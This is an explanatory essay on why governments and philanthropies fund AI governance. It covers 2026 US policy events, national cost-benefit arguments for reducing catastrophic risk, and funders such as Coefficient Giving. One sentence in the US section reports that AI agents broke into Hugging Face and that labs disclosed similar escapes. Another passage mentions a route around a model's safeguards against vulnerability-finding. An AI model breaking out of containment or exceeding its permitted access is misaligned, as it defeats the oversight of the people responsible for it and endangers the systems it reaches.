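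Democratic governments also answer to people who have no money in AI. Someone whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre can vote even if she owns no shares in a lab and buys nothing from it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes AI as a volatile issue in the November 2026 midterm elections and says lawmakers of both parties are taking notice of widespread opposition to data centres. Votes are a crude measure of opinion on AI, since voters also weigh taxes, immigration and other issues.

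Governments also work on AI governance because they are responsible for their whole country, whereas a lab's owners can lose only what the lab is worth. Only a government has a duty to consider both the harm when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital and the benefit to patients if AI sped up medical research.

All this describes what governments could do. What they actually do depends on which officials decide and what those officials stand to gain.

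### What each part of government gains

Elected politicians gain from benefits that voters notice before the next election, such as a new factory. Voters don't notice a disaster that was prevented, so politicians find it easier to respond to an accident than to prevent one. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks. The administration was under mounting pressure after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and labs had disclosed similar escapes, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

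Security agencies get blamed when they fail to prevent attacks and when rivals get ahead. For AI, these two worries conflict, because staying ahead favours fast development while preventing attacks favours holding models back. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026).

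Security officials also tend to focus more on who might be dangerous than on what might be. The June order applied to foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. But according to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. An American criminal could use such a workaround just as a foreign one could. Officials probably chose export controls because they were the strongest legal power available.

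When a drug regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify, whereas most of the people who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it would have saved them. This pushes regulators towards delay, but they also depend on the industry for information and later jobs, which pushes them towards leniency. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how visible the harm is.

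The US Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is instructed in its founding memorandum both to organise cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

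Technical institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute employ scientists to test models, and they build their reputations by finding dangers early and measuring them well. But they depend on ministers for their budgets and on labs for access to unreleased models, so they have some reason not to embarrass either. In 2025, their governments removed the word "safety" from both institutes' names.

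### The United States in 2026

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan also has sections on biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national security risks. It treats safety mostly as a part of national security, which helps explain how the same administration could both oppose regulation and shut off a leading company's best models.

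Anthropic described the June problem as narrow and, according to Mondaq, complained that the government hadn't given detailed written support for its position. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let the company release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". A department spokesman said officials had worked to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the remaining restrictions. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

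These events suggest that the administration doesn't simply do what the industry wants, since it hurt one of the country's most valuable AI companies over a security worry. But they are also weak evidence of a safety policy, because no lab could learn from them how secure a model has to be.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered the executive branch to use it.) Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises four layers of control:

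1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The administration gave up little by signing it, since it didn't require anyone to slow down, and gained an answer for worried voters five weeks before the midterms. At the signing, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place.

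Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton. Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump gave the group the goals of keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of all Americans. The group reports to him and his chief of staff.

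At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Clayton said afterwards that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. NDTV reported that, according to the White House, the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

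The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write the risk study. OnMSFT reports that its first members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen. Huang and Zuckerberg signed the accord, and Andreessen's firm is one of the main funders of the campaign against AI regulation. All three know the industry well, and the study may still be candid. But if it finds little need for binding rules, readers will not be able to tell whether that finding came from the evidence or from the members' interests.

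On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's signatories, who agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the January date, so a company could miss that date without breaking its commitment. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them might face an FTC case for deceiving consumers, but nobody has brought such a case over the accord.

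Congress may apply more pressure. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years.

### China, the European Union and Britain

China's government wants AI to raise growth without weakening its control over information. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A few days later, China began requiring companies to label AI-generated text, images and video. Since 2023, it has also required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The Communist Party doesn't face competitive elections, but it cares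 what chatbots tell people because it has long treated unrest as a threat to its rule.

China also wants independence from American technology and will accept losses to get it. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The order left Chinese labs with less computing power in the short run but brought Chinese chipmakers more customers.

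American officials often argue that limits on US labs would be pointless because China would race ahead regardless. China's rules are some evidence against this, since they slow its companies' product releases. But the rules mainly cover models' public output, so they don't show that the Chinese government would give up a military or economic advantage to lower the risk of losing control of AI.

The European Union has the most extensive binding law on AI. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to meet transparency and copyright rules since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Most of these developers are American, so strict rules burden the EU's own industry less than they would burden Silicon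 Valley. Access to around 450 million consumers gives foreign companies a reason to comply.

The EU also wants its own AI industry, which gives it a reason to regulate less strictly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200bn of AI investment, including €20bn for very large computing centres. That November it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, partly to reduce the burden on business.

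Britain has less leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it, and a lab would lose less by leaving the British market than the European one. The government has mostly tried to attract investment and to know more about frontier models than other governments do. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. A month later, the government renamed its safety institute and shifted the institute's focus towards security and crime. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

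All four governments want growth and security. They differ mainly in what else they want and in how much they could lose from strict rules. The US has the most frontier labs and has been the most reluctant to bind them by law, while the EU has few and has gone furthest in regulating them. This is consistent with national interest, but Europe also has strict rules on food, chemicals and privacy, so a general preference for regulation could explain some of the difference.

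### Would national self-interest be enough?

If governments look mainly to their own citizens, it matters how much they would do about AI risk on that basis alone. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that they would do far more than they do now. Their argument uses cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to roads and medicines, and the core of it is one multiplication:

benefit = population × value of a statistical life × fall in each person's risk of death

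The *value of a statistical life* measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. American policymakers use roughly this figure.

For a US population of 330 million and a policy that lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is

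330 million × $10m × 0.001 = $3.3tn

That would be worth almost any price a government could realistically pay. The calculation excludes foreigners and future people, and it doesn't depend on anyone being altruistic.

Whether a fall of 0.1 points is plausible depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

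1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

This comes to about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. An average American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, which gives a personal risk of about 1.03% per decade. Shulman and Thornley reduce this slightly to account for people who will die of something else first, and arrive at about 1% per decade, roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

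At $10m per life, removing that whole risk would be worth $33tn to Americans, more than the US economy produces in a year. Lowering each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.3tn. A policy that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points would be worth about $1.8tn, because it reduces each American's risk of death by only 5/9 as much.

AI makes up more than half of the total. Applying the same steps to Ord's 10% alone gives an American about a 0.6% risk of dying in an AI disaster over the next decade. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three because human-level AI, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't exist yet. Ord got his figure by multiplying his estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2120 (50%) and the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe (20%), neither of which comes from a record of past cases.

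In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. He also values a life at $10m, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, he finds that it could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

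He compares this with the pandemic. The US effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison can also support a more modest conclusion. By his own arithmetic, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, or about 30% of a year's GDP. The US gave up only a fraction of that, even when people were dying and the danger was widely reported.

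The largest sums warrant caution partly because the $10m value per life comes from choices about tiny risks. A worker may accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but few households could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. The formula is more reliable for small reductions in risk, and the case for spending more depends only on those. For example, the draft bill would give CAISI $100m a year, or $1bn over ten years, and would pay for itself if it cut each American's risk of death by one in 3.3 million.

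National self-interest alone would justify governments doing much more on AI governance than they do now, at least in large, rich countries. It wouldn't justify everything worth doing for the world, so some measures would still need an international agreement.

### Why governments spend so little

One per cent of US GDP is about $300bn a year, or 3,000 times the budget that the draft bill would give CAISI. A column in the newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. Several explanations for the gap are plausible, some more than others.

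Many officials doubt that the risk is anywhere near 1%. Their doubt explains less than it seems to, because removing a risk a hundred times smaller than Shulman and Thornley's figure would still be worth $330bn to Americans. Doubts about whether the money would help are harder to answer. Nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would lower the chance of a disaster, and Jones's results depend on that. A minister who thinks the money would achieve nothing should refuse to spend it, however large she thinks the risk is.

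Short terms of office also weaken the incentive to prevent catastrophes. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the chance of a global catastrophe in any four-year term is about 0.7%. A president who funds prevention is therefore sure to face the political downsides, but would probably have left office before the prevented disaster would have happened.

The people who would benefit are also the kind of large, diffuse group that Olson expected to stay unorganised. A reduction of 0.1 points is in theory worth $10,000 to each American, but no one receives that money.

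Trump has rejected calls for more AI regulation because he thinks it would hinder the US in its competition with China. But this argument applies only to measures that slow American companies down. Testing models, securing hospitals against cyberattacks and paying for safety research needn't give China any advantage, so rivalry is a poor reason to keep the research budget small.

### What the calculation leaves out

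Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the risk fell by the same amount for everyone alive and each life were valued at $10m, the $3.3tn benefit would become roughly $80tn. Analysts usually assign lower values to lives in poorer countries because people there can pay less for safety, but a globally impartial person would object to that too.

Counting only citizens can also distort policy, because a measure that moves danger abroad looks as good as one that removes it. The June order, a mild example, cut foreigners off from models that can find software vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit these vulnerabilities, but defenders also need to know about them. A calculation that counts only citizens leaves out the loss to a foreign hospital that could have used the models to secure its systems.

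Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future people out of their argument, although they want longtermists to support their policy. The usual longtermist argument is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which implies that a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for a minuscule fall in the risk of extinction. Voters would never accept this, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, since the same measures protect present and future people.

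They allow for some exceptions, such as refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilisation. Refuges would do little for most people alive today, so cost-benefit analysis alone wouldn't justify the cost. They think governments should still fund them to the extent that present voters are willing to pay. That could be a good deal of money, because even people who aren't longtermists can think that the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of the deaths. They might, for example, hate the idea that everything earlier generations built would come to nothing.

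### Would a central AI regulator do better?

One remedy is an agency whose only job is to prevent AI disasters. It would outlast any one president and could represent the diffuse majority. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft *America's AI Action Plan* while at the White House, objects that a central AI regulator would have bad incentives of its own.

One objection to an AI regulator is that it would have the same incentive to be slow that drug regulators have. It would get the blame for any disaster caused by a model it approved, but hardly any for the cures or inventions it delayed. Its budget and importance would also grow with the public's fear of AI, so it would have little reason to announce that a danger had passed.

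A drug regulator deals mostly with drug companies, doctors and patients, but general-purpose AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, drivers, programmers and many others. All of these groups would have a reason to lobby an agency that could block AI models, and each could present protecting its jobs as a matter of safety. The government also has its own interest in AI, which it wants for its army and police. An official who can withhold permission could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one.

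Defenders of regulation can reply that most of these dangers depend on how a legislature designs the agency. The legislature could limit the agency to catastrophic risks and to the few companies that train the largest models, which would give a teachers' union or a bar association little to gain from lobbying it. It could also set deadlines after which a model may go ahead unless the agency objects, require the agency to publish its reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. Ball's worry about scope is strongest when applied to later legislatures, which could still widen the agency's powers.

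The reply is more convincing about arbitrary power. The US has no central AI regulator, but in June 2026 the government forced a company to shut off two models, although it had no published standard for frontier models. An agency that had to give written reasons would have had less freedom than the Commerce Department did. A government that fears for national security will probably intervene with or without a regulator, so the relevant comparison is between a regulator with rules and a White House with discretion.

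Ball has proposed an alternative in which government licenses private bodies to set and check safety standards. Labs that opt in and meet the standards would get some protection from lawsuits. Several bodies could compete, so no single office could block a technology. But the labs would choose which body to join, and a body that loses members when it is strict has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord face it now. A government could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself or revoking the licences of lax ones, but either would again put a public official in charge of deciding what counts as safe.

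## Why philanthropies fund AI governance work, and through which organisations

Rich donors can fund scrutiny of AI labs that is independent of the labs, which choose and pay their own auditors. Donors can also plan further ahead than politicians, who have short terms of office. The largest donor in this field is Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its governance team gave away more than $140m that year, which is more than CAISI would get annually under the draft bill in Congress. Other donors fund AI governance for quite different reasons, and some of them disagree with Coefficient about the main dangers.

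### The donors' argument

The case for giving money to prevent an AI catastrophe has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on a worldwide scale.
2. Preventing one would protect everyone, including people who paid nothing.
3. Companies and governments will therefore spend too little on prevention.
4. Donors can pay for some of what is missing, because they need neither profits nor votes.
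5. The money does more good there than it would elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, starts from the premise that AI systems could do catastrophic harm within perhaps 15 years, because people misuse them or lose control of them.

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains why prevention is underfunded. He treats the chance of extinction as depending on the world's dangerous capabilities and its capacity to defend against them. Companies have strong reasons to build capabilities because they are profitable, but weaker reasons to build defences because much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Future people can't vote, bargain or sue, and no market lets them pay for their own survival.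 Governments are also tempted to free-ride on each other.

Leigh uses a standard formula for social welfare to show what makes extinction different from other disasters:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. W is an expected value, written with E, because nobody knows how long humanity will last. A war or a recession lowers consumption for a time, but extinction sets S to 0 and removes all the wellbeing that would have followed. The size of that loss depends heavily on ρ. At 5% a year, the top of the range that economists usually use, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Leigh expects most people to reject that conclusion.

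The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more ambitious version of the argument in 2013. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. He sees a moral case for putting the prevention of such risks above every other global public good, because the loss would include everything that later generations might have had. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

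Suppose that a $1bn measure lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Among the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8 million lives in expectation. If ten trillion people could live in the future provided humanity avoids extinction (an illustrative number), it saves ten billion more. Ethicists disagree about whether those future lives should count. On the *total view*, a future with more good lives is better. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and it can't be worse for people who never exist.

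Donors don't have to settle that dispute. Saving eight million lives for $1bn works out at $125 a life, while very good global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one. At $5,000 a life, the measure would match those charities if it cut the risk by only 0.0025 percentage points. But nobody can measure a change that small, and donors still need some reason to think their money reduces the risk at all.

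Self-interest wouldn't lead a donor to pay, because even a billionaire bears only a minute share of a worldwide loss. The argument therefore needs a donor who gives equal weight to people in every country, and who would want the $5bn measure that no single country would buy. Donors can also free-ride on each other, because a foundation that cares about the result may be just as happy for another foundation to pay. Donors who don't need votes can support unpopular work, but voters can't remove them for being wrong, which is one of the main objections to philanthropic power.

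### Paying for influence

Few donors could afford a $5bn measure, and none can order a lab to be careful, so they pay for research and advocacy that might persuade a government to act. Suppose a $10m grant to a think tank has a 5% chance of getting a government to adopt a measure that costs $1bn and is worth $10bn to the world. The measure's net gain is $9bn, so the grant's expected benefit is $450m, or 45 times its size.

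The same grant might also have a 2% chance of producing a bad rule that costs the world $20bn. That would reduce the expected gain by $400m, to $50m. However large the risk of a catastrophe is, governance grants are therefore a good buy only if donors can tell good policy from bad.

Most such grants will achieve little. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement by a smaller funder that also funds AI governance work, the occasional very large success should justify the whole portfolio. This approach, called "hits-based giving", makes a funder hard to judge, because good and bad funders alike would expect a run of failures.

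The best-known success comes from nuclear security. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, supported research at Harvard on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons, and its president helped bring the researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress soon passed the senators' programme, which deactivated more than 7,000 warheads. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* quotes Joe Biden calling the programme "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history" and describes it as an inspiration.

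The example shows that research can influence a government at the right moment. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because funders pick a success as their model. The warheads were also easy to count, and hardly anyone doubted that they were dangerous.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Even a worthwhile grant may be a poor choice if the money could do more good elsewhere. Many of these funders have ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good per dollar. Its usual test asks how large a problem is, how few resources it gets and how much progress extra resources would bring. One common version multiplies the answers:

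good per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar, so it is high when a field has little money.

A funder that follows this test makes its own field less neglected. An extra $1m adds about 0.28% to a field that spends $351m a year, but only 0.1% to one that spends $1bn. If nothing else changes, the extra million does about a third as much good in the larger field. To justify expanding that fast, a funder has to believe that the problem has become more important or more tractable, or that the field was far too small to begin with.

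Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he used to doubt that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He became more convinced of its importance because he half expected AI progress to slow each year and it didn't, though he notes in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation is also how bubbles form. He thinks the work has become more tractable too, because researchers can run more useful safety experiments on more capable models. That is a better argument for technical research than for governance work, where think tanks still have to persuade legislatures.

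### How much Coefficient gives

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supports about a dozen causes, including AI, malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It directed over $1bn in 2025, of which more than $200m came from donors other than Good Ventures.

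Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Yet in March, Berger had warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

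None of those totals is a governance budget. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving job advertisement for its global catastrophic risks (GCR) work, gives a figure of over $140m for the governance team in 2025. Coefficient doesn't say whether the $351m includes this money. If it does, governance made up about 40% of the total; if it doesn't, governance made up a little under 30% of the two sums combined.

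The largest grants of 2026 mostly support technical research. They include $160m for Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that policymakers also use, will get $68m over three years.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for making grants quickly. Its staff think that AI with very large effects on the world may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire people before they can use that money well. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10m grant took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Faster decisions leave less time to notice a grant that might do harm, which is a bigger worry in policy than in most charity.

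Coefficient says it is limited more by staff than by money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from its May 2026 hiring campaign, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30m in grants in the first year. A commenter who sometimes advises another AI safety fund found this hard to believe, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10m. Coefficient's side replied that some such groups want money from other donors, some would spend extra money less well than the alternatives, and others were waiting in a queue. The queue partly supports his point, because a fund with lighter checks could have paid those groups sooner.

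### What the governance call asked for

The call for proposals that closed in January shows what Coefficient means by useful governance work. It invited projects in six areas:

- *Technical AI governance* covers the tools that rules depend on, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- *Policy development* means proposals with enough detail for a government to debate and carry out.
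- *Frontier company policy* concerns what labs could do voluntarily or under law, including incident reporting and outside audits.
- *International AI governance* looks for ways that major states could cooperate.
- *Law* includes liability, antitrust and help with drafting.
- *Strategic analysis and threat modelling* examines how a disaster might happen and how soon.

The call excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. This would normally rule out a study of bias in hiring software and most work on copyright. Work on fairness can still have value on this view, but it addresses a different problem from the one the call was meant to fund.

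The exclusion applies to only one of Coefficient's programmes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate Coefficient call, worth $10m to $30m, on how advances in AI affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. That call includes policy work and is unrelated to extinction.

Applicants for the governance call first had to explain how their project would reduce the likelihood or severity of a catastrophe. Staff also considered the applicant's record and judgement. If a project passed this stage, they looked more closely at what could go wrong, whether the budget was reasonable and how large the grant should be. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2m a year.

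The call's criteria for judgement included *scope sensitivity*, which means letting the size of a problem affect how much one cares about it. People often fail to do this. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A scope-sensitive applicant would recognise that a project affecting a hundred times as many people might deserve much more effort, even if it made a duller story. The criterion favours applicants who already think quantitatively, as the funder does, though Coefficient said in the call that it expected many strong applicants to hold views that differ significantly from those of most of its staff.

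### From choosing projects to creating them

Coefficient closed the governance call partly so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and creating organisations to fill them. According to the May post, staff decide what the field lacks, recruit a founder and help the new project start. Their list of needs includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

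Because the funder has the idea first here, it has more influence over what the field does than it would with an open call, where applicants propose the ideas and the funder picks among them. Berger's letter warns against a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He values funding any work that meets the funder's standard, whatever strategy it follows, because grantees often know their own field better than the funder does.

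Coefficient Giving now has a separate team for US policy. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced the team's leader in July. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress and had early support from Coefficient. He describes philanthropy's job in policy as making sure well-vetted ideas are ready and thoughtful people are there to debate the tradeoffs. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* adds the aim of building cross-party coalitions that can survive a change of government. Each grantmaker on the team will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

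### Other donors with other concerns

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shares Coefficient's fear of catastrophe but gives money away differently. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $35m in 2025. Temporary advisers estimate how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and software uses their estimates to calculate a proposed split. Tallinn also holds firmer policy views than Coefficient appears to, judging by its broad call. He favours restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, certification of data centres and off-switches. Coefficient funds a range of approaches, and Berger writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

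Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy people who want to give to causes such as AI governance, and it directed more than $60m in 2025. Advisers like Longview can make the field less dependent on a single donor, but may not make it much more diverse if they recommend the same organisations for the same reasons.

Other foundations fund AI governance because they care about rights, labour and democracy. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500m over five years. They argue that a handful of companies are deciding how AI will change work, schools and public life, and that the people affected should have more say. The pledge averages $100m a year, which is similar to what Coefficient's team spent on governance in 2025, but it also covers education and culture, so the amount for AI governance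 must be smaller.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why these foundations don't want to wait for a catastrophe. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. Many families fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. For a donor concerned with rights, this is a clear case of what AI governance should prevent. But a project to prevent the next one would probably have failed Coefficient's test, because such a scandal could not plausibly kill billions of people.

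Both groups of funders have a reason to limit the power of frontier labs, and a law on outside audits could serve both groups' purposes, but they compete over attention and priorities. A foundation concerned with labour may think that talk of extinction distracts officials from harms that are already happening, while a scope-sensitive donor will reply that the possible future harms are much larger. Their disagreement depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether preventing today's abuses would also help prevent it.

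Market-minded donors worry more about the inventions that regulation would prevent. Foundations connected with the industrialist Charles Koch have long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where researchers have argued for "permissionless innovation". On this view, people should be free to build new things unless someone can show serious harm, because nobody can list in advance the inventions that a licensing system would block. These donors also see themselves as defending the many future customers and patients who don't know what they would lose. The argument for permissionless innovation is weakest when the harm would be too large for society to correct afterwards.

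The groups overlap. Watney once held a fellowship at Mercatus and worked on technology policy at the R Street Institute, another pro-market think tank. Coefficient also runs an economic growth fund, which supports removing rules that hold back housing and science. So it doesn't generally favour more regulation, and its case for AI rules rests on the danger being unusually large.

### The organisations that do the work

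| Organisation | Main work | Where much of its money has come from |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Research on frontier AI policy; fellowships | Coefficient and like-minded donors |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy papers for officials, many on security | Coefficient and like-minded donors |
| Institute for Law & AI | Legal research on advanced AI | Coefficient and like-minded donors |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Studies of technology and national security | Coefficient |
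| RAND | Research on many subjects for public clients | The US government; Coefficient for some AI work |
| AI Now Institute | Research and advocacy on corporate power | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research on how AI affects people and society | The Nuffield Foundation |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy from the American right | Conservative and market-minded donors, among others |
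| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in government | Coefficient and like-minded donors |

The organisations at the top of the table are linked to Coefficient by their subject matter as well as their funding. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began inside Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism. The Institute for Law & AI published the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*.

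CSET is part of Georgetown University in Washington and opened in 2019 with a $55m grant from Open Philanthropy. It studies topics such as computer chips and China's AI industry, which interest defence officials whether or not they worry about human extinction from AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked at the White House and then became head of RAND.

RAND depends on Coefficient far less. In 2023 it received more than $15m from Open Philanthropy, a few per cent of its annual revenue. Coefficient's grants have still supported influential work at RAND's Meselson Center, which produced *Securing Model Weights*, a report on how to stop thieves and foreign spies from stealing frontier models. Google DeepMind has used the report's five security levels in its own safety framework, a modest example of how a grant can affect a lab's rules.

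AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute focus on the people AI affects. AI Now, in New York, criticises the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies and takes no corporate donations. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain in 2018. The institute does research and also runs exercises in which members of the public discuss a technology at length and make recommendations, so that policy reflects more than expert opinion.

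The Foundation for American Innovation wants technology to strengthen the United States and is sceptical of heavy regulation. Dean Ball, the critic of central AI regulators, joined it in 2025 after leaving the White House. He proposes that private bodies set safety standards, which is also a form of AI governance, so a donor who distrusts regulators may still have reason to fund the field.

### Fellowships

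Fellowships pay for people to work in policy rather than for research papers. The Horizon Institute places technology experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Congress has few staff with technical training, so one person who understands how labs test models can greatly help an office drafting a bill.

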